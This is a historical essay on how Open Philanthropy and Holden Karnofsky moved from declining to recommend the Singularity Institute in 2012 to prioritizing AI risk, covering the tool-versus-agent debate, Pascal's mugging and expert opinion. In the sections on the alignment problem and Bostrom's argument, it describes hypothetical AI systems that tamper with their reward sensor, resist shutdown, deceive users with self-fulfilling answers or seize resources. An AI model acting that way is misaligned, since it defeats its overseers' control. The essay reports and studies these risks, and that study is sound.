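# How Open Philanthropy came to prioritize AI risk, 2012 to 2026: one argument or several lines of evidence

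## The funder, the people, and what counts as several lines of evidence

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation. Its staff choose causes by comparing how much good a dollar could do in each, and most of the money has come from one married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2012 GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, reviewed the Singularity Institute, then the main group warning about potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence, and declined to recommend it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made those risks a major priority. Holden Karnofsky wrote both the 2012 review and the 2016 announcement. It is less clear whether he changed his mind because of several separate pieces of evidence, one argument, or one circle of people.

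Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities whose work was proven and cost-effective and that could use more money. Early in 2011 they began to ask how to judge ideas that could never meet that standard, and in September they announced GiveWell Labs to look for such ideas. Their partner was Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had started that year. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and an independent organisation in June 2017. *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving* (GiveWell, 2017) still lists Tuna on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Open Philanthropy's. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) reports that the staff had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, and it dates the AI safety work from 2015.

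Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy through the years that matter most here, left in April 2024, and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. His wife is Anthropic's co-founder and president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). Anthropic did not exist in 2016, so the stake cannot explain the decision made that year, but it is a reason to prefer what he wrote at the time to what he says about the decision now.

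The main steps run as follows:

- 2012: GiveWell declines to recommend the Singularity Institute, which later takes the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- October 2014: Open Philanthropy's leading candidates among global catastrophic risks are biosecurity and geoengineering, with AI one of several other contenders, as Karnofsky (2014), in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*, reports.
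- 2015: Open Philanthropy publishes a report on AI risk as a possible cause and helps to fund a research competition that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had organised.
- May 2016: Karnofsky puts the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more and announces the new priority.
- 2016 and 2017: Open Philanthropy makes grants to MIRI and to the AI laboratory OpenAI.
- 2020 and 2021: its researchers produce their best-known AI timelines, which are forecasts of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and Joe Carlsmith sets out an argument that AI could seize power.
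- 2022 to 2026: faster progress in AI, new surveys of researchers and the funder's own spending supply later evidence.

### Why one person's views counted for so much

In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from September 2016, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy's founders had "explicitly designed" its process so that key individuals, himself included, would carry major weight in the choice of strategies, causes and grants. He compared this to a hedge fund or venture capital firm, where a change in the partners' view of the world can properly change what the firm buys. In most large institutions, a change of mind at the top has to pass through committees and outside reviewers before it moves much money.

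Open Philanthropy's *Hits-based Giving* (2016) explains the reasoning behind the design. Suppose one grant of $1 million would certainly prevent 500 early deaths, and another has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The two have the same expected value (the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up), and Karnofsky was willing to choose either. But he suspected that much of the best philanthropy would come from rare and enormous successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. Such grants seldom have strong evidence behind them beforehand, and expert opinion is often divided or hostile, so a funder who waits for consensus will miss them. Karnofsky instead relied on people who knew a subject deeply and whom the staff had good reason to trust.

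Karnofsky saw the danger in this. He and many of the staff belonged to the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and he lived with friends who shared that interest. As precautions, he said staff should disclose their connections, look for the best counterarguments, understand the main issues for themselves, and consult colleagues without social ties to a grantee. He also thought it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed with a position. But he would not exclude friends as advisors, because he would lose the advice of some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He accepted that this carried some risk of an intellectual bubble.

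This makes Karnofsky's own reasoning unusually good evidence about why the institution acted. It also limits that evidence, because the fullest public record of what persuaded him as the decision-maker is his own account.

### The two terms at the centre of the case

The value alignment problem is how to make a powerful AI system pursue goals that match what people want. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), illustrated it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to behave in whatever way gets it the most of a numerical reward. The AI company DeepMind had built such a program to play Atari games, with the score as its reward, and it became very good at many of them. A much more capable learner that can act outside a video game could tamper with the sensor that measures its reward so that the sensor always reports the maximum, and then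 try to stop anyone from shutting it down or undoing the change. This would correctly solve the mathematical problem, but it is nothing like what the designers intended. The behaviour might appear only once a system had become quite sophisticated, so tests on weaker versions could miss it.

Karnofsky classed such failures as accidents, distinct from misuse, in which a government or a terrorist group deliberately uses a powerful system to cause harm. He expected AI progress to be good on the whole.

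"Transformative AI" is Open Philanthropy's own term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it a rough definition and a detailed one. Roughly, it means AI that brings about a change in civilisation at least as great as the one that came with farming or with industry. Under the detailed definition, a system qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

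- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people come to regard as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

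Neither definition strictly implies the other. Karnofsky thought anything meeting the detailed definition would very probably meet the rough one, and he used the detailed one in his forecasts.

The term "transformative AI" is deliberately broader than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, and artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. A system could transform the world without being either, for instance by generating and testing scientific hypotheses so well that research sped up as much as it did in the Scientific Revolution. It also need not be conscious. This breadth affects the forecasts, because AI is likely to reach a target with many possible routes sooner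 than one that requires matching every human ability.

The definition also leaves open whether the transition goes well. Evidence that transformative AI is near, such as a survey of researchers or a trend in computing power, does not show that anyone will lose control of it. The alignment problem could also be real even if transformative AI is a century away. The case for prioritizing AI risk needed some support on both points, and evidence about one should not count towards the other.

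### Chains of reasoning and clusters of perspectives

In June 2014, two years before the decision, Karnofsky described how he thought such choices should be made. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) contrasts two ways of making decisions. A sequence thinker breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts the conclusion those guesses imply. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several perspectives and weighs the conclusions they lead to, limiting how much any uncertain perspective can influence the result.

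Suppose a cousin asks for a loan to start a business. A sequence thinker might guess that the business has a 10% chance of success and would return fifty times the loan if it succeeded, calculate an average return of five dollars for each dollar lent, and lend as much as possible. A cluster thinker does the same calculation, but also asks how loans within families usually end, why the bank refused, and whether the cousin tends to finish things. The cluster thinker still counts the calculation in favour of lending, but doesn't let it outweigh everything else, however large the possible return, because the 10% is a guess.

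Karnofsky's illustration compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might improve the odds of space colonisation. His imaginary sequence thinker halves the first charity's estimated lives saved per dollar twice, to allow for weak evidence and possible incompetence. The space charity's estimate is cut by 95% because its numbers are speculative, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% for unfavourable expert opinion and another 95% for the poor record of similar charities. The vaccination charity keeps a quarter of its original estimate, and the space charity keeps one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other's, which it could easily be if it counted the whole future population of other planets.

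Cluster thinking prevents that result through what Karnofsky called "sandboxing". A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. An argument gets more weight if it is more robust, by which he meant roughly that its conclusion is more likely to survive more information and better thinking. The two methods give the same answer when a calculation is robust enough to outweigh every other perspective.

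Readers quickly found the weakness in cluster thinking. Robert Wiblin, commenting on the post, imagined astronomers discovering that the universe was 10²² times larger than anyone had thought. He said a cluster thinker who had already given the space charity the highest rating for potential impact would not change their decision. Nick Beckstead objected that one very uncertain but very important consideration, such as a conceivable route to a nuclear meltdown, should sometimes outweigh many trivial ones. Karnofsky replied to Wiblin that an ideal reasoner might well ignore the astronomers' news. Beckstead was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and he joined Open Philanthropy's staff that December.

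AI risk is very nearly the case they were arguing about, with immense stakes and a poorly known probability. Karnofsky's rule in 2014 was to explore with sequence thinking and to make the final choice, including the choice between causes, with cluster thinking. He allowed limited bets on promising ideas that were probably flawed, provided that the bet helped people to test and refine them. He also conceded that he had sometimes dismissed chains of reasoning too fast, and among his examples were the views of effective altruists on the most worrying global catastrophes. To win over a cluster thinker, he advised, ask whether arguments built on "substantially different mental models" reach the same conclusion. By that standard AI risk needed more than one argument in its favour, and the arguments had to differ in substance. (How much agreement is worth when the sources overlap is a matter for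 calculation.)

### Three explanations of the change

One explanation is that several lines of evidence converged. Karnofsky gave a version of it in May 2016 for his view of when transformative AI might arrive. He had considered expert surveys, trends in computing power, and detailed discussions with his technical advisors, chiefly the AI researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He thought that each kind of evidence had major flaws, and that none of them supported a probability below 10% for transformative AI within 20 years. In his September account he added other causes of his change of mind, including the reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the rise of deep learning. But he also described the changes in his thinking as interrelated and partly driven by one another, which makes them harder to count as independent evidence.

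A simpler explanation is that the decision rested on one expected-value argument, which multiplied the stakes by a probability. The best evidence for this is Karnofsky's statement that the stakes exceeded those of any American policy issue Open Philanthropy had taken up, to a degree that "more than compensates" for a 10% chance of relevance within 20 years. On this reading, the surveys and trends only had to keep the probability from looking negligible, because the stakes were so large. Early supporters of the Singularity Institute had made a cruder version of the argument to Karnofsky, saying that the institute's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. He rejected that reasoning, known as "Pascal's Mugging", and in 2016 he maintained that his own case was different because he had investigated the probability and had not merely failed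 to rule it out. The difference is real, but it makes the expected-value argument depend on how good the investigation was.

The remaining explanation is the influence of the effective altruism community. The mild version is again Karnofsky's own view. He wrote that attention to AI risk had come significantly, though not exclusively, from people in effective altruism, and that as his opinion of them rose he became more inclined to think their arguments sound. He had also concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. If he was right, it was reasonable to listen to them. The suspicious version is that he was persuaded by friendship. Karnofsky expected readers to wonder about this and called his changing social circle a "relatively minor" factor. He disclosed that Beckstead was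 his housemate and that the three technical advisors were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism.

These explanations can all be partly true, because the multiplication needs a probability, and that estimate relied heavily on advisors who came from the community. Three kinds of fact help to tell the explanations apart.

Karnofsky had accepted by early 2015 that the alignment problem was a real risk, and during 2015 he changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive. A short timeline therefore cannot have first convinced him of the risk, though it could have moved AI up the list. The timeline reports of 2020 and 2021 came too late to have caused a decision made in 2016, but they can confirm it or count against it.

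Bostrom and a co-author wrote the survey that Karnofsky considered the most useful available, and Bostrom also wrote the book whose reception did much to change Karnofsky's mind. The survey's answers came from AI researchers and do not simply repeat Bostrom's opinions, but the survey and the book are less independent than they look in a list.

Karnofsky wrote that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible, the cause would still have been important enough to be a focus area, but he would not have ranked it so highly. He also wrote that his estimate of that chance could have been much lower if his advisors had found a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems in AI, or had given him different odds. Surveys and trends mattered "secondarily". These are his own reports of his reasoning, in documents that defend his decision, and nobody can test what he would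 have concluded without the advisors. But he wrote them at the time of the decision, and they give the advisors a larger role than someone arguing for several equal lines of evidence would want.

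## 2012: GiveWell declines to recommend the Singularity Institute

In 2007, five years before he published his reasons for not recommending the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky met several people who told him about it and its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he recalled accepting that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle, that its arrival might matter as much as almost anything in history, and that its goals would not necessarily match human ones. But he doubted that the institute's work would help, and until about mid-2011 he also doubted that he was qualified to judge.

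### Leaving it to the experts

Readers kept asking GiveWell about the institute, and Karnofsky replied briefly in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (June 2010). He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think donating to the institute was a strong opportunity to do good. He admitted that he knew the issue only from reading two blogs and talking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar. In the comments that August, he raised a concern about charities working on existential risks, which are threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He thought most arguments for supporting these charities would have sounded just as good whatever the facts about the present day, the proposed projects or the people running them.

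In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff, who said that they spent about $500,000 a year, that half or less of their income came from the investor Peter Thiel, and that they had no immediate plans for more money. According to his notes, he told them that he agreed with many of their most controversial views but that his intuition was against their particular research. Because he knew so little about AI, he then set that intuition aside and looked at how better-informed people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments. The people he knew personally and thought best placed to evaluate the arguments mostly disagreed with them, for the same reasons he did. In 2011, four years before he began consulting the advisors behind the 2016 decision, Karnofsky was therefore already relying on the technical judgement of people he knew, which at that time counted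 against the institute.

When Karnofsky remarked that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute, its staff named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had become a donor after spending several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and finding nobody. Karnofsky said that a conversation with him might help to change his mind. They spoke by phone on 10 May and exchanged emails until late June (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn put the chance that an AI disaster would kill everyone at 10% or more, and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, later one of Karnofsky's technical advisors, was also on the call and argued the sceptical side. He suspected that the comparison was completely wrong, and that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were ideas so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to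 what actually happened.

Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed much less about when AI might arrive. In June 2011 Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two decades. Karnofsky replied that the estimate did not sound unreasonable and was not a key point of disagreement. He was only declining to dispute Tallinn's number, and his own 2016 estimate of at least 10% within 20 years was for transformative AI, a broader category. Even so, it is hard to argue that he turned the institute down because he thought AI was far away.

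He told Tallinn that he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the arguments, or if he saw a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than him. Over the following months he became more confident in one of his own objections, that a powerful AI could give advice without acting on it. The institute's supporters had no answer that satisfied him, while friends in technical fields outside that circle often found the idea intuitive.

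### Three objections to the institute's argument

Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* in 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with the institute's supporters. GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend the institute, but he asked readers to attribute the arguments only to him. Nine people had commented on a draft, including Amodei, Nick Beckstead and Cari Tuna, though he noted that they did not necessarily agree with it. Several people close to the later decision to prioritize AI risk were therefore already around Karnofsky when he made the 2012 decision, so their presence alone cannot explain why he reversed his view.

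He began by summarising the institute's case. Within 20 to 100 years, someone might build an AGI vastly more intelligent than people. It would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and would act to get the highest score it could. Nobody would be able to stop it. People value only a tiny part of what is possible, so almost any utility function would lead to disaster unless its designers had taken great care to make it "Friendly", meaning reasonably in harmony with what humans want. The institute hoped to work out how to do that before anyone built an AGI.

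Karnofsky's first objection was that even a Friendly AGI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that the institute had built one, had a formal argument that it was Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. The proof could contain a mistake, as proofs in cryptography still do after decades of practice. The formal definition of safety might not capture what the programmers meant, or what they meant might itself be disastrous. The system could also have a mistaken model of the world that nobody noticed until it had made large changes to the world. By the institute's own reasoning, one small error would be enough to cause a catastrophe. His objection rested on a belief that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He admitted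 that he had no tight argument for the 90%. The objection gives a donor less reason to fund the institute but, if anything, more reason to worry about AI.

He then argued that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of system. Google Maps is better than any human at planning routes. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both start with the same step:

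1. Calculate which action A would do most to raise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D.
2. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the probable consequences of A and the alternatives to it. An agent carries out A.

If programmers can separate these steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so people should expect the same of AGI unless someone showed otherwise. A tool-AGI would have no motive to deceive its users, would let them inspect its reasoning, and could help them test a utility function before anyone gave it to an agent. The institute, by contrast, was preparing to switch on an agent that had to be right the first time.

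Some people expected AGI to emerge from a program that repeatedly rewrote its own code, but Karnofsky thought such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. He also thought a tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it. He took more seriously the objection that people would race to build agents to gain power. But he thought anyone reckless enough to do that would probably ignore Friendliness theory as well, so the remedy was security against such people.

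Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's scenario depended on a long chain of assumptions, above all a sudden jump from specialised programs to AGI. He expected specialised programs to keep improving until they had either changed the world beyond recognition or given people much better ways of thinking about AGI, and either would make theories from 2012 useless. He had told Tallinn that the work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. He also thought the distinction between intelligent and Friendly might disappear. The programmers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, so part of being intelligent was already doing what people wanted. He put the chance at more than 90% that the Friendly/Unfriendly distinction would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant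 or unimportant. He concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect would make extinction more likely.

He mentioned other doubts, including whether AGI was close enough to matter and whether a hostile one would attack people or negotiate with them. (Humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes but have not managed to get rid of them.) He wrote that if these had been his only objections, he would have found the institute's scenario likely enough to justify investment.

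### The organisation and its missing endorsements

The rest of the criticism concerned the institute itself. Karnofsky thought its staff and supporters believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, but said enjoyable essays about basketball would not show that their author could play. He wanted the institute to aim for achievements that outsiders would recognise, such as commercial products. In February 2011 he had suggested speech recognition or translation software, and the staff had answered that publishing generally useful AI research might help someone else build an unfriendly system first.

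Karnofsky also raised the 2009 theft of $118,803 from the institute, whose budget that year was $541,080. He considered the loss of more than a fifth of a year's budget a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both, and had seen no satisfactory public explanation. In the discussion below *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, a representative said the board had expected donors to punish the institute for reporting the theft. The board reported it anyway, partly because such thieves often move through many nonprofits before one is willing to prosecute.

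The lack of impressive endorsements takes up only a few paragraphs of the 2012 post. Supporters had pointed to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had found no public statement in which either man agreed with the institute's specific views, and suspected that both disagreed. (There was some support from within the field. Tallinn had quoted Moshe Looks, who led Google's work on AGI, telling AI developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky.)

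The silence of experts mattered more to the decision than those few paragraphs suggest. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that it had been "the most important data point" in his early years of thinking about the institute. He had assumed that any sufficiently important topic has qualified experts, and that if they ignored an argument, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. His best guess was that the counterargument had to do with tools and agents. The 2011 interview notes support this memory, because in them he sets aside his own opinion in favour of what better-informed people seemed to think.

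The refusal rested on several reasons, but they were not independent. Karnofsky trusted the tool argument partly because it would explain the experts' silence, and he took that silence as evidence that some such argument existed. Both reasons weakened when he later came to believe that most of the experts had never considered the question.

### Pascal's mugging, and the case for the cause

Some supporters thought none of these objections mattered, because even a tiny chance of success would justify the money. Karnofsky called this argument Pascal's mugging, a term that came from the institute itself. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, a stranger threatens to cause an unimaginable amount of suffering unless the victim hands over a few dollars. The victim is almost sure the stranger is lying. But the stranger can always threaten enough suffering to outweigh the victim's disbelief, so a simple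 expected-value calculation favors paying.

Beckstead had pressed Karnofsky, in comments on the 2010 post, on when a small chance of a large benefit counts as a mugging. He argued that a voter in an American swing state may have about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Nobody calls voting a mugging, so a 1 in 10 million chance of lowering existential risk by 1% could also be worth paying for. In his reply at GiveWell, Karnofsky agreed that low probabilities were not the problem. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He used "mugging" to mean a case where he had no sense of the probability except that it was very low, and where only the size of the stakes made the offer attractive. He felt that way about the institute's chance of success.

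The institute's leaders agreed with him. In February 2011 the staff told him that they did not make the argument themselves, though others might make it on their behalf, and Vassar and Yudkowsky had publicly rejected it. The leaders believed that the danger was likely and that their work had a real chance of reducing it, so Karnofsky had to answer that claim.

He criticised the institute rather than the whole field. In the 2012 post he described reducing the risk of global catastrophe, and human extinction in particular, as a relatively promising cause, and said it was on the agenda for GiveWell Labs. But he thought it was a mistake to support an organisation just because it was the only one working on a problem. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later, and to say publicly what it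 was for. This would give other groups a reason to enter the field and the institute a reason to improve.

### The institute's replies

Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, said that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. In the comments he added that many of the institute's recent improvements, such as a donor database and basic tracking of expenses, were things a beginner's guide to nonprofits would recommend. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisors, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

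Karnofsky was less willing to drop his objection that the scenario rested on many assumptions. Muehlhauser argued that the purpose of a Friendly AI team was to develop expertise in which kinds of research would still be relevant as the technology changed, which would make Karnofsky's doubts about any one scenario a reason to have such a team. Karnofsky answered that an organisation with a broader mission should have a more impressive record, and that the institute's record was not good enough.

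Yudkowsky's strongest reply to the tool argument was that "just show the user a plan" is simple only in English, because a programmer has to specify mathematically what makes a report good. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system scores its answers by how accurate they turn out to be. It could tell him that he will certainly die soon. If he kills himself in despair, the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. If the system instead scores its answers by how well things turn out, it may give false answers whenever they lead people to do what it rates as good.

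People would also struggle to check the advice. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cured cancer, biologists might be unable to confirm independently that the protein would fold as predicted. Computer scientists had needed decades of research and a cluster of computers to find a way to solve any Rubik's Cube in 20 moves. A program that could outdo humans at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, and would then no longer resemble Google Maps.

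He also denied that most software works by giving advice. A car does not ask the driver's permission before applying stability control, and trading programs place orders too fast for anyone to approve them. Programmers leave people out wherever consulting them isn't worth the trouble. Even if tools were the best approach, he argued, the world would still need specialists who could see how a design might go wrong, and the institute was trying to provide them. Yudkowsky also questioned Karnofsky's estimate of a 90% chance that a carefully checked design would fail. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 experts would miss something, given that human values are complicated but not infinitely so.

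Karnofsky was not persuaded that advanced software had to be incomprehensible. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings, which combined 107 algorithms and made individual predictions that would be hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of examining it, and asked for cases in which the tool approach had failed.

### The tool argument now that companies sell agents

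Events since then have partly supported both sides. Karnofsky was right that people could build broadly capable systems without giving them the power to act. A chatbot that answers questions and leaves the user to act on the answers is close to what he meant by a tool, and chatbots now handle a far wider range of subjects than any software could in 2012.

But AI companies have also turned the same models into agents that write and run code or operate other software. These agents work much as Tallinn described in May 2011, when he warned that someone could connect a question-answering system to a "trivial" master program that repeatedly asked it what to do next and carried out the answers. He also expected competing groups to feel pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but did not think it was very relevant. He had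 written that Google Maps would not drive a car unless someone connected the two, and that no reasonable person would be tempted to do so. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, and a reader commenting on Karnofsky's 2012 post had pointed out that robot cars would be agents, useful in a way that answering questions could never be.

This is strong evidence against Karnofsky's claim that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, but it does not refute his claim that tools are safer. He had suggested giving a system more autonomy in stages, dropping a human check once experience showed that the step worked, and many agent products now do something similar by asking for approval before certain actions. The spread of agents also does not confirm the institute's picture of an AI with one explicit utility function, since nobody writes such a function for the agents now on sale.

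A weaker point in the tool argument was its assumption that users would be able to see how a system reached its answers. Karnofsky himself conceded this by 2016. He had learned more about deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on data, and thought it made such transparency extremely hard to achieve. He had also come to think that with reinforcement learning it might be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools, but now saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

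### What he said would change his mind

Karnofsky closed the 2012 post by listing ways to persuade him. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies that the institute had officially approved. Muehlhauser submitted three pieces totaling 13,940 words, and they did not change the verdict. Karnofsky also said he might reconsider if the institute gained more impressive achievements or endorsements, and that clear public statements from Thiel and Kurzweil supporting its arguments would shift his views somewhat.

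Karnofsky's 2016 account of his change of mind mentions neither man. The endorsement that mattered came from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who agreed that there was a value alignment problem after Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Russell's endorsement did not extend to the institute, by then called MIRI. But Karnofsky came to think that MIRI had improved its operations, particularly its focus, and Open Philanthropy gave it a grant in 2016.

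## 2013 to 2015: why the silence of experts stopped counting against the risk

Karnofsky turned down the Singularity Institute in 2012 partly because he took experts' silence about its worry, value alignment, as a sign that they had good counterarguments. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he described giving up this inference as the most important change in his thinking between 2012 and 2015. The change took about two years, as he learned more about what AI researchers had and hadn't considered.

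### Asking people who worked on AI

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet more people who worked on AI and machine learning. He gathered from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subjects that concerned MIRI, as the institute was by then called, or were reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious. The colleagues did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. His evidence was hearsay, but if researchers avoid a subject to protect their reputations, their silence is weak evidence about whether it deserves attention.

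In January 2014 GiveWell's staff opened a "shallow investigation" of AI risk, their term for a brief look at a possible cause. Karnofsky and his colleagues published notes from interviews with three senior computer scientists: Tom Mitchell (Carnegie Mellon), Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley), and Tom Dietterich (Oregon State). According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), Dietterich thought the AI community was concerned about the risks advanced AI might pose to society.

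Russell was more specific. He found it hard to imagine how programmers could give a machine an acceptable way of weighing its options. Training it with rewards might not avoid the problem, because someone still has to define when the machine has earned a reward. But Russell was already involved in the debate. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) lists him as an advisory board member of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Jaan Tallinn, a MIRI donor, had co-founded.

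That June, Alexander Berger, then a GiveWell analyst, ranked the leading candidates among global catastrophic risks in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014). He put biosecurity first, geoengineering second and AI third, and warned that colleagues disagreed about AI. He believed that most academic AI researchers did not see the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, and he would normally have deferred to them. But he had not found a rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that supported their lack of concern, and he thought it could be worth paying for one even if it showed that they were right.

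Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying that he found the cause substantially more promising. The staff were trying to learn whether the lack of activity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now". He guessed the latter, and hoped to make the cause a priority if he was right. He also wrote that the stakes were large enough to justify work on AI risk even if that work was relatively unlikely to make a difference.

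Karnofsky wrote this before *Superintelligence* appeared, so the book's reception could have strengthened his suspicion about the experts but not started it. He had also begun to argue from the size of the stakes, while conceding that most experts disagreed with him.

### *Superintelligence* and its critics

Nick Bostrom's book came out that summer. Its central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Once an AI matches human intelligence, it may improve so quickly that it gains a decisive lead over everyone else. Bostrom thought a fast or moderately paced transition more likely than a slow one, though he did not rule out the latter.
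2. A very intelligent system need not have wise or kind goals. It could care only about calculating the digits of pi, and a goal like that is easier to program than human welfare.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and remove threats to itself. People could be threats, and their bodies contain atoms that the system could use for something else.
4. Unless its designers have taken special care, the first such system could therefore easily cause human extinction.

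Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's book before its release and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though stated more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, it attracted much favourable attention. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) names Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman among those who cited it. None of them was an AI researcher, and MIRI had an interest in advertising their support, but the response was still far from what Karnofsky had expected.

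Russell replied to the book's critics in a discussion on Edge.org, a site where scientists and writers debate ideas. His support mattered more because he had co-written a leading AI textbook. He argued that a machine optimising a quantity that depends on only some of the variables in its world will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if a delivery system's objective includes only speed and the number of parcels delivered, the system has no reason to drive safely when dangerous driving gets parcels there sooner. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would also try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both would help it do its task.

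Karnofsky thought the critics mostly failed to answer this. He and his staff considered the Edge discussion broadly representative of the case against worrying, and agreed with Russell that many contributors were attacking weaker arguments, such as the idea that machines would become conscious and turn evil. No AI researcher he saw used anything like his own distinction between tools that advise and agents that act. In 2012 he had guessed that researchers were ignoring MIRI because they thought advanced AI would work as a tool. If that were true, someone would probably have mentioned it once a widely discussed book raised the question. His friends also reported that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

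Russell's agreement was not entirely new to GiveWell. He had expressed much the same worry in a February interview, and according to GiveWell's notes he mentioned Bostrom's work by name. His Edge reply to the critics put his reputation behind the worry in public, but GiveWell should not count the interview and the reply as the views of two experts.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Karnofsky's staff paused their investigation when they learned that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn had also co-founded, was planning a conference on the same subject. The conference took place in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, with about 80 participants from AI research, industry, economics, law and ethics. Howie Lempel, who worked on global catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy, attended with Jacob Steinhardt, one of its technical advisors.

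"Essentially everyone" at FLI's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico signed an open letter by the end, according to *2015*, FLI's review of the year (Conn 2015). The letter recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". Thousands more signed later, and the list came to include the founders of DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had done much to develop deep learning. FLI published a document on research priorities with the letter, which covered loss of control as one of many topics, including jobs and the law. Its passage on runaway self-improvement quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers who had been sceptical of the idea but still wanted more research on how to understand and check complex systems.

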